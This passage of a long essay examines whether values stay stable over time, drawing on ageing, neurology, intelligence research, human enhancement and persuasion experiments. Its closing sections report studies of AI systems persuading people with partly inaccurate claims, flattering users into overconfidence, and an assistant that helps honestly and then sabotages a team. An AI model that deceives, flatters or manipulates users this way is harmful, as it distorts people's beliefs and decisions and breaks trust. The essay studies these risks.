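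Another reader doubted that there would be only one possible outcome. AI affects the society people grow up in, and those people then correct the AI. Over several generations, this could lead to many different stable outcomes, even if the people of the time approved of every step. He suggested preferring whichever path keeps humans able to survive as hunter-gatherers. That test would rule out a future of people who do nothing but stimulate their brains' pleasure centres, but a cruel society could easily pass it.

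*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* is more optimistic and argues that an AI learning human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. Convergence would help if those values were sound, or if the AI aimed at what people would want when fully informed and thinking clearly. The panel studies cannot show whether people get closer to that standard as they age. They record that people become more caring and less interested in power, but not whether this happens because they reflected well or because they conformed to what others expect at their age.

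### Rigid minds and restored copies

Very old minds might stop drifting because they become unable to change. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected uploaded minds to become less flexible with experience, as ageing people and old software do, until younger copies replaced them at work. He was mainly concerned with skills and habits of thought, but values might harden too. Suppose the correlation between a person's current values and their values at fifty initially fell by 1 per cent a year. If that rate halved every 50 years, the correlation would never fall below about 0.48, whereas at a constant 1 per cent a year it would be almost zero by the age of a thousand.

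Ordinary ageing gives this idea mixed support. People become more stable as they leave youth, but in Roberts and DelVecchio's data the increase stops at around 50. In the Dutch panel, the oldest generation was less stable than the next-oldest. Illness and bereavement may explain that decline, and uploaded minds might avoid both.

Rigidity preserves bad values as well as good ones. A mind too rigid to become cruel may also be unable to recognize that it has always been cruel. Replacing old minds with younger copies would restore some flexibility, but the copies would share the original's mistakes, whereas children often disagree with their parents.

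Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its values more deliberately, by storing a detailed record of them and protecting it from copying errors, and pursue those values for millions of years or more. If the record were an uploaded mind, its keepers could restore an earlier copy whenever the current one had drifted. If they restored the doctor to her state at fifty every ten years, the correlation between her current values and those she held at fifty would never fall below about 0.83, even if all her values drifted at the rate in the first row of the table.

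She would, however, lose whatever she had learned in those ten years, including any discovery that she had been wrong. Someone copied in 1972 who firmly believed that the law should forbid interracial marriage could still be defending that view in 2972. Her keepers could instead wake the earlier copy only to advise her current self, who would then keep what she had learned. But her current self, if corrupted, could ignore the advice, and giving the copy a veto would let it block real moral progress.

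Restoring copies also makes distributional shift worse. A doctor who lived for a thousand years would at least meet new situations gradually and could learn from some of her mistakes. A copy of her made at fifty and woken a thousand years later would have the values she was trusted for, but would have to apply them in a world she knew nothing about.

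## Evidence about enhanced minds from clinical cases and studies of intelligence

No one has raised a person's intelligence far beyond the normal human range, so the closest evidence about enhanced minds comes from patients whose treatment had psychological side effects and from comparisons between people of different intelligence. Medical treatment can change what a person wants within weeks, far faster than ageing does.

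### Drugs that make people gamble

People with Parkinson's disease lose brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and the pursuit of rewards. Drugs that imitate dopamine, called dopamine agonists, ease stiffness and tremor, but some people who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for a study published in 2010. About 17 per cent of those taking agonists had at least one of these four disorders, compared with 7 per cent of the others, as MDedge reported when the team first presented the results. The rates for compulsive buying alone were 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. A drug manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, but the researchers chose patients at random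 from those with clinic appointments, so the figures are more representative than a collection of case reports. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same gap in Luxembourg, with 15.4 per cent of patients on agonists affected and 6.9 per cent of the rest.

More patients develop a disorder at some point than have one on any given day. In a French study that followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years, 52 per cent of those who took an agonist and had no disorder at the start developed one, NEJM Journal Watch reported. The disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs, according to MDedge. This pattern makes it likely that the drugs caused the disorders, although in all these studies doctors chose who took agonists instead of assigning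 them at random.

It is less clear that the drugs changed anyone's values. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that affected patients more often had an impulsive personality or a history of such disorders, so agonists may partly strengthen desires that people already had. A retired teacher who loses his savings at a casino may still think gambling is foolish, in which case his desires have changed but his considered values have not. If he now thinks gambling is a fine way to live, the drug has changed his values too. The published rates do not distinguish between these two cases.

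### The patient with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial, and she discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, according to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She also tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but she always demanded it back soon afterwards.

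Her pleas suggest that she still cared about the life the device was ruining. Her ability to act on those values failed, which can do just as much harm as losing them. Her relatives could take the stimulator away for a while. But if someone could adjust their own brain and also had power over everyone around them, nobody could keep the controls from them.

### Personality after brain stimulation

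Doctors use deep brain stimulation, which delivers a steady series of electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, to treat Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, some psychiatric disorders. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Stimulating his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, greatly reduced his symptoms. About six months after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and the Dutch songs he had liked for decades.

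Liking Johnny Cash is harmless, and Mr B. was happier than before, so this is value drift without any sign of corruption. But the current seems to have switched the preference on and off without giving him any reason for it, unlike the way someone learns to love jazz by going to concerts. There is no obvious reason to assume that it could only affect tastes in music.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a more serious case. Three years after his operation, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgement but made his physical symptoms much worse. His doctors let him decide while he was clear-headed, and he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. He therefore used sound judgement to consent to a state in which his judgement would be unsound. He presumably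 wanted to be able to move, not to carry out his manic plans, so consenting to a treatment does not necessarily mean approving of the values it produces.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose using the reversibility of stimulation to find out what patients authentically want. Reversibility is an advantage over drugs that take weeks to wear off, but it doesn't settle which state to trust. The man with mania was clearly a better judge with less stimulation, but Mr B., who was terrified and obsessive without it, may have been a better judge with it.

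Doctors tend to write up striking cases, so case reports are a poor guide to how common such cases are. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found little evidence that personality traits change after the operation. But most of the studies they reviewed were small, only one was a randomised trial, and few had looked at goals and values.

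Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, came closer to measuring values. Patients named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour or independence. They and their partners or carers rated these characteristics before surgery and twice in the following year. By the patients' ratings, 4 of the 49 showed a meaningful fall in at least one characteristic, while 23 showed only rises. The carers' ratings were similar. Some of the improvement may be recovery, since the disease had already weakened many of these characteristics.

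Patients' reports are more negative when they are asked to look back. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 patients said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become more neurotic. They answered a median of four years after treatment began, by which time their disease had progressed and their memories of their earlier selves may have faded. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues warn that even the kind of trial critics have called for may not show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020), Pugh mentions the strain of adjusting to being well after years of illness as another possible cause.

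### Beliefs after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs interest ethicists because people often say that one dose changed their whole outlook. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, questioned people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Participants' beliefs moved away from physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. In an analysis of 122 people, the shift was modest, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. The shift was related to how emotionally in tune participants had felt with others at the ceremony, and this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Some may have adopted the group's beliefs rather than discovered something for themselves.

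The same paper includes a trial in which 30 patients with depression received psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and 29 received an ordinary antidepressant. Beliefs shifted more in the psilocybin group, but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.041), which assumes the direction of the effect in advance; a standard two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

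Later research suggests that how researchers recruit people strongly affects how much belief change they find. In one survey with advertisements that mentioned belief change, 36 per cent of respondents recalled being non-believers before their experience, and only 13 per cent afterwards. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, instead recruited people who were about to take psilocybin, using advertisements that did not mention beliefs. Average agreement with materialism, on a scale from −3 to 3, was −1.07 before and −1.05 two to three months later. Religious belief also hardly changed. However, most participants dropped out before the end, and there was no comparison group.

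People in this study did come to attribute consciousness to more things. Average agreement that some insects are conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38. This could matter morally, because someone who starts to believe that ants can suffer has a new reason to avoid hurting them, even if the person's principles haven't changed. A drug can therefore change how a person treats others by changing a factual belief that is very hard to check.

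In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) gave 89 healthy volunteers a low dose of psilocybin, a higher dose or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, the groups did not differ in personality, but volunteers who had taken psilocybin reported larger changes in their values, including a greater increase in concern for others. On a scale where 2 means a strong increase, the low-dose group rated this change at 0.53, the higher-dose group at 0.66 and the placebo group at 0.15.

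But the questionnaire asked people how much they thought they had changed, and most of them could surely tell whether they had taken a psychedelic. In the same trial, tests of empathy and social responsibility that volunteers took before and after the dose showed no difference between the groups. Psilocybin probably changed how people saw their values more than it changed the values themselves. An enhanced person's own report could mislead in the same way, and it may be the first evidence anyone has.

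### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome, judging how good it would be and weighing it by its probability. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what people care about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it and that you can't understand until you try it. You can't imagine the life well enough to value it, and their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar.

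Critics reply that we can often rely on other people's reports. Somebody who has never tasted a durian can reasonably ask people who have, and prospective parents can look at studies of how parents fare. This answers the first difficulty well, but the second less well. If the experience changes people's standards, their later satisfaction reflects the new standards. For example, Bob, whose AI turned him into a happy conspiracy theorist, would also have recommended the change.

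Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to have a child. It is much less comforting for someone about to become far more powerful than everyone else, because other people would have to live with whoever that person became.

### From patients to enhanced people

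Clinical cases show that changing a person's brain can disrupt what they want, how well they control themselves, and whether they notice that anything is wrong. We cannot infer from them how often careful enhancement would do the same, because the patients were already ill and their doctors were trying to treat tremor or pain, not to preserve values while raising intelligence. A team that tested for changes in values at every step might avoid most of these failures.

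Enhancement could also be riskier than these treatments. An agonist or an electrode makes a fairly crude change to a brain that otherwise works much as it did before. A large increase in intelligence would probably require much more extensive changes. The patients also had doctors who were at least as capable as they were and could reduce the dose.

Testing on volunteers would help, but ruling out rare failures takes many people. If 49 people went through an enhancement and none became dangerous, the true rate of failure could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 people with no failures. Even then, the trial could detect only problems that appear while it is running, in people who do not yet have the power the enhancement might eventually bring.

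### Whether clever people reason more fairly

Greater intelligence might protect people's values by helping them spot bad arguments. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak tested part of this idea by studying myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions or group. In one of their experiments, American students read that a certain car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. When the car was German, 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it, but only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American.

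Students with higher scores on university admission tests showed about as much myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own opinions when weighing evidence, as other students. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review, concluded that the bias has very little relation to intelligence. More intelligent people do better on many other reasoning problems, especially when told to set their opinions aside. They seem able to reason fairly but no more inclined than others to do so unprompted. However, these studies mostly compared university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population.

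Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. More numerate people were better at seeing that those who used the cream did worse. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The experimenters varied the headings so that the right answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it.

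People were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the most numerate. Kahan argued that numerate people used their skill to find the right answer only when they disliked the tempting wrong one, and otherwise accepted it.

Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), who used a large probability sample of Americans, found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It is also hard to know how much of the original pattern was bias. If someone has good reason to believe that gun bans work, a table that suggests the opposite deserves a second look, just as a surprising laboratory result does. So there is little reason to fear that intelligence makes people more partisan, but the work of Stanovich and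 his colleagues still gives reason to doubt that it makes them much less partisan.

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary et al., 2008) provides some evidence on the other side. Among 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 held more anti-racist and socially liberal views at 30, partly because they had gained more qualifications. They may have reasoned their way to better values, or been quicker to learn which values the educated people around them admired. If educated people in a society admired cruel values, the second mechanism would lead more intelligent people to hold crueller views.

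### Why clever people cooperate

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students an intelligence test and then, without telling them why, put those with high and low scores into separate groups. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In the main version, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both betrayed. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner got 50, and the partner got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

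The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, the more intelligent group cooperated much more, while the other group cooperated less. Differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects.

The likely reason is that players who think ahead can see that cooperation earns more over a whole game. A game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect about 192 points each. A player who betrays a cooperative partner in the first round, after which both betray each other, can expect about 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. In a single round, betraying a cooperative partner would earn two points more than cooperating. Intelligence made much less difference in games where thinking ahead mattered less.

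This is encouraging for societies in which people need one another, since making everyone smarter might help them keep agreements. It provides little evidence about how a person would behave after becoming so capable that nobody could retaliate. Intelligence would help that person see that they were effectively always in the last round of a repeated game.

### Moral enhancement

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people smarter could be disastrous unless they also became morally better, because it is easier to do great harm than great good. A driver can kill several people in a moment, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, including weapons research, and put the means of mass killing within reach of more people. A tiny minority would be enough to cause a disaster. If one person in a million wanted to kill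 on a huge scale, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and if one in a hundred of them had the ability, 80 people could do it. Persson and Savulescu thought altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic methods might one day strengthen them.

John Harris, another philosopher, replied that this would threaten what he called the freedom to fall. In his view, there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people who could not choose evil would not be good. He also thought that much immorality comes from false beliefs and poor reasoning, so that learning the facts about other races, for example, would make a racist less racist. He therefore argued that the best moral enhancement is the familiar kind, including education and better thinking.

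Persson and Savulescu answered that making people more caring need not take away their choice. Most of us already find it almost impossible to torture a child, and we don't think of ourselves as less free than someone who is tempted to do it. Their answer seems right to the extent that the treatment strengthens motives people can still examine and overrule. Harris's other point is harder to assess, because Deary's findings fit it but the myside studies suggest that people can get much better at reasoning without applying it to their own side.

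A more practical problem with moral enhancement is that someone has to decide what counts as better. A drug that makes people kinder to those close to them might make them less fair to strangers. Someone whose values were already corrupt could also use the technology to spread those values.

### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and making it smarter, an approach he called augmentation. This would avoid the need to write human values into a machine, but he warned that the motives might not survive the process. For uploaded minds, he suggested testing each enhancement on a few copies first, while unenhanced copies checked whether the enhanced ones were still trustworthy.

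Interest in human enhancement has grown with worry about AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* recommends making humans smarter to reduce the danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for halting the race to superintelligence and using the time to enhance people who could then work on alignment. Existing evidence applies much better to some enhancement methods than to others. Genetically enhanced children would grow up among other people, and the first of them might be no smarter than the smartest people alive now, so studies of ordinary intelligence would be somewhat relevant to them. But children born in 2027 would not be adults until the mid-2040s. Brain implants and uploading could change adults much faster and further, beyond any case for which we have relevant records.

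*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay published on LessWrong in June 2026, proposes using brain–computer interfaces to make selected people superintelligent. It argues that companies barely understand the inner workings of the AI systems they train, whereas people have some access to their own minds and can notice when their values start to shift. Because the essay holds that "value stability scales with introspection", it says an implant would have to translate its signals back into ordinary brain activity every few steps so that users could keep following their own thoughts. It also recommends choosing people with long records of helping others and enhancing several at once, so that no single person's quirks would decide the outcome.

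The essay acknowledges that most people's values are not very stable, particularly when they have just gained power, but notes that few people have tried to make them stable. It mentions the patient with the thalamic electrode and predicts that most such traps would be debilitating. Someone who only presses a button, for example, could not take over the world. Failures that leave someone fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, are more worrying. The essay offers no tools for dealing with failures that nobody predicts.

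Clinical evidence counts against relying on introspection alone. The woman with the dial could see what was happening to her but still could not stop. A change to the brain can also damage a person's ability to notice the damage. The man with mania lost his insight along with his judgement, and regained both when doctors adjusted the device.

Healthy people are also worse at introspection than they think. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Greater intelligence may not fix this. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that more intelligent people were just as likely to believe they were less biased than others, and if anything slightly more likely. Enhancement might improve introspection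 directly, which is the hope expressed in the essay, but nobody has shown that it does.

The essay oddly defines its main term, "value stability", as the tendency to take one decisive action that makes the world safe for a long period of collective reflection, while interfering as little as possible in human culture. Someone could fail to meet this definition despite keeping the same values for a century, or meet it and become a tyrant the following year.

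A commenter on the essay thought the most important thing to look for in a candidate was a record of keeping promises that were hard to keep, without expecting a reward. The commenter reasoned that general kindness might develop into a theory that it is right to replace existing people with happier ones, but a promise to existing people would still stand. The essay's author doubted that a mind that grew out of kindness would kill anyone, but agreed that a record of commitment mattered and admitted having no principled way to select for it. The commenter also noted that an enhanced person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be their intellectual partners. Friendships and marriages are only a partial guide to this, because both people in them grow.

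The same commenter doubted that any formula for safe self-improvement exists, and suggested changing a mind in small steps while keeping an earlier version that could examine the new one and undo the change. This would have caught the mania, because an observer with sound judgement could see the debts growing. It works less well when the new version reaches a conclusion through an argument the earlier version cannot follow. The earlier version must then either trust that argument or, like the doctor's restored copy, risk blocking real progress.

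## Experiments and observations on persuasion and manipulation

An enhanced mind might give its earlier self an argument too clever for that earlier self to judge, and an AI could do the same to anyone. Dai feared a search for wrong but persuasive arguments about people's basic values. Nobody seems to have run one, but researchers have run smaller searches for ways to influence what people see, which button they press and what they think about politics.

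### Pictures that mislead people

Adversarial examples in people are simplest to look for in vision, because a photograph usually has a correct label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, each altered to push neural networks towards a different wrong label. In one experiment with 389 participants, someone might see two pictures of an omelette and be asked, with no time limit, which looked more like a cat. The smallest alterations changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Participants still chose the picture that the networks favoured on 52 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose that picture on 85.3 per cent of trials.

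An effect of two percentage points is tiny, and it appeared when participants had no better reason to choose either picture. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them a single picture and asked what it was, even when the alterations were eight times as large.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much bigger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photographs of animals using neural networks that had learned to resist small alterations. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90 per cent of their answers did not match the original animal. When the alteration aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The alterations were equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20, well short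 of the typical difference between two photographs.

Alterations designed with ordinary networks had hardly any effect on the same task. The attack worked only when the attacker's model processed pictures roughly as people do, so better models of people should make better attacks possible. The participants may not have been wrong, however. A picture of a dog altered in this way can contain recognisable traces of a frog, so someone who reports a frog after a brief glimpse may be describing what is there.

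*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a reason for caution about the whole comparison. In its experiments, people agreed with networks about adversarial images only at near-chance levels once the researchers controlled for details such as which answers were available. Much of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. People do seem to have adversarial examples for vision, but share few with an ordinary image classifier.

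### An opponent trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer what people do. In their first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a happy or sad face showed whether each choice had won. Before each choice, a program set which squares would win. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square.

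The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The program then practised against this network, because practising against real people would have taken far too long. When the program played against 157 new people, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

In simulations, the program placed wins on the target until the player settled on it, then used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If the player strayed, the program briefly placed wins on the target more often. It never misreported a result. Players who came to prefer the target were drawing a sensible conclusion from the wins they had seen, so the program relied on controlling their evidence at least as much as on any flaw in their reasoning.

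Accurate knowledge of people mattered here too. The program that had practised on human data succeeded 76 per cent of the time against the imitation of human players, compared with only 58 per cent for a program that had practised against a standard learning algorithm.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare symbol appeared, a program raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials, although it had no information about the individual player. The third task was a ten-round investment game. The player could send money to the program, the experimenter tripled it, and the program decided how much to return. A program trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. Another program, trained the same way but to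 even out the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extended the idea to teams of people with an AI assistant that helped honestly for 10 rounds and then attacked for 15. In 13 teams, the assistant used a machine-learned model of how the team trusted it, and scores fell significantly below the level predicted from the first 10 rounds. In another 12 teams, it used a simpler psychological model, and the fall could have been due to chance. The samples are small. Teams might also have done worse because they were tired, but that wouldn't explain why the assistant with the machine-learned model did significantly more damage.

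These experiments changed behaviour for the length of a game. A player who keeps choosing the left-hand square would presumably stop once that choice no longer led to wins, because the player has not come to care about the square itself.

### Defending the opposite opinion

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which seem more central to a person than a choice between squares. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 moral statements. Half saw general principles, and half saw current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. When people turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came off the survey sheet. By the time they went back to explain their answers, two of the statements had been replaced by their opposites, but the ratings beside them were unchanged.

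Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had just said. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, as participants failed to correct about a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen the most extreme rating.

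Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick on voters during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected at most 22 per cent of the altered answers. The Swedish experiment also shifted voting intentions, but an Argentine one, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, did not. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, have since used the method to manipulate religious beliefs and attitudes.

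To find out how long such changes last, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*) secretly altered two answers given by each of 140 people on a university campus. Participants accepted about half the alterations. Where they had accepted an alteration, 73 per cent of their answers had crossed to the other side of the scale when they answered again minutes later, and 41 per cent were still there after a week. For unaltered questions, the figures were 11 and 12 per cent.

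These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people who accepted an alteration had been less confident of their original answer. A fairer comparison also includes the altered answers that people corrected. By that measure, opinions had moved about 13 points towards the false answer on a 100-point scale within minutes, but less than 5 points after a week. Among people who accepted an alteration, the shift was larger if they had explained the false answer, so they seem to have partly persuaded themselves. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

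*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether people really fail to notice when their choices are swapped. In its first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and the researchers sometimes presented the rejected one as the person's choice. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of these swaps at the time but later identified 84 per cent. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, a sign of surprise. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

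Some people who defended the wrong moral opinion may therefore have been playing along. But photographs are easier to remember than a survey's exact wording, and few of the people in the park said they had noticed anything, even after the experimenters revealed the trick. Playing along also explains less well why opinions had shifted a week later. The experiments are good evidence that people can argue sincerely for a position because they believe they already hold it. They do not show that anyone's deeper values changed, since someone may defend email surveillance one day and oppose it the next while caring about both safety and privacy throughout.

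### What schools can instil

Governments have tried to change values on a much larger scale. China introduced a new high school politics curriculum between 2004 and 2010, in some provinces earlier than in others. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the old textbooks with those who had studied the new ones. Because provinces switched in different years, the researchers could separate the curriculum's effect from differences between regions or year groups.

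Students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Their ideas about democracy had also moved closer to the official view. These effects were still present at university, but the evidence that the students behaved differently was mixed. The students were an academic elite who had paid close attention to their textbooks, so the reform may have affected other pupils less.

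Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined a far more extreme case in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, using surveys of about 5,300 Germans from 1996 and 2006. Among people who had grown up under the Nazis, the share of committed anti-Semites was two to three times as high as in the whole population. Old age does not explain this, because people born even earlier were less anti-Semitic. The difference was largest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so Nazi schooling worked best where children were likely to hear the same things at home.

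Hatred of a whole people is much closer to a basic value than an opinion about taxes is, and in these Germans it survived defeat, occupation and half a century of contrary teaching. This is the best evidence that deliberate effort can corrupt values for life. Even so, most people who went through Nazi schools did not answer as committed anti-Semites fifty years later. The regime also controlled children's lessons, youth groups and radio for years, and the war may have affected the same generation in other ways. An adult who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes is in a very different position, although a child who grows up with an AI tutor and companion might not be.

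### Conversations with AI models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of AI persuasion. In them, 19 AI models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, a model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most convincing. Persuasion training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent.

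The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed to begin with. A month after people talked to one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive combination were inaccurate.

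In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81 per cent higher than a human debater's. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent), and the researchers measured agreement only straight after the debate. In Hackenburg's much larger trials, tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point, so personal data may matter less than Salvi's result suggests.

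Both studies measured opinions on particular policies, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone might, for example, start to support a policy after learning that it costs less than they thought. Paid participants also give an AI their full attention and hear nobody argue the other side, which is seldom true of voters in a real campaign.

### Flattery and biased help

An assistant can influence people without trying to persuade them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they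 were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers more highly.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). In experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made users more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. Users also tended to see that chatbot as unbiased.

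Writing assistants can have a similar influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave people automatic suggestions that favoured one side while they wrote about topics such as the death penalty. Across two experiments with more than 2,500 participants, the writers' opinions moved towards the suggestions. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Like the students who explained their altered answers, these people may have persuaded themselves by writing the arguments. The main results of all three papers concern effects soon after the conversation or writing task, and Cheng's participants reported what they intended to do about their quarrels, not what they did.

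For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had an AI system classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by how likely each was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A user's value judgement might be distorted, for example, if they let the assistant decide whether their partner is a bad person. The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100. At the second rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 conversations with that risk every day. Milder cases were much more common.

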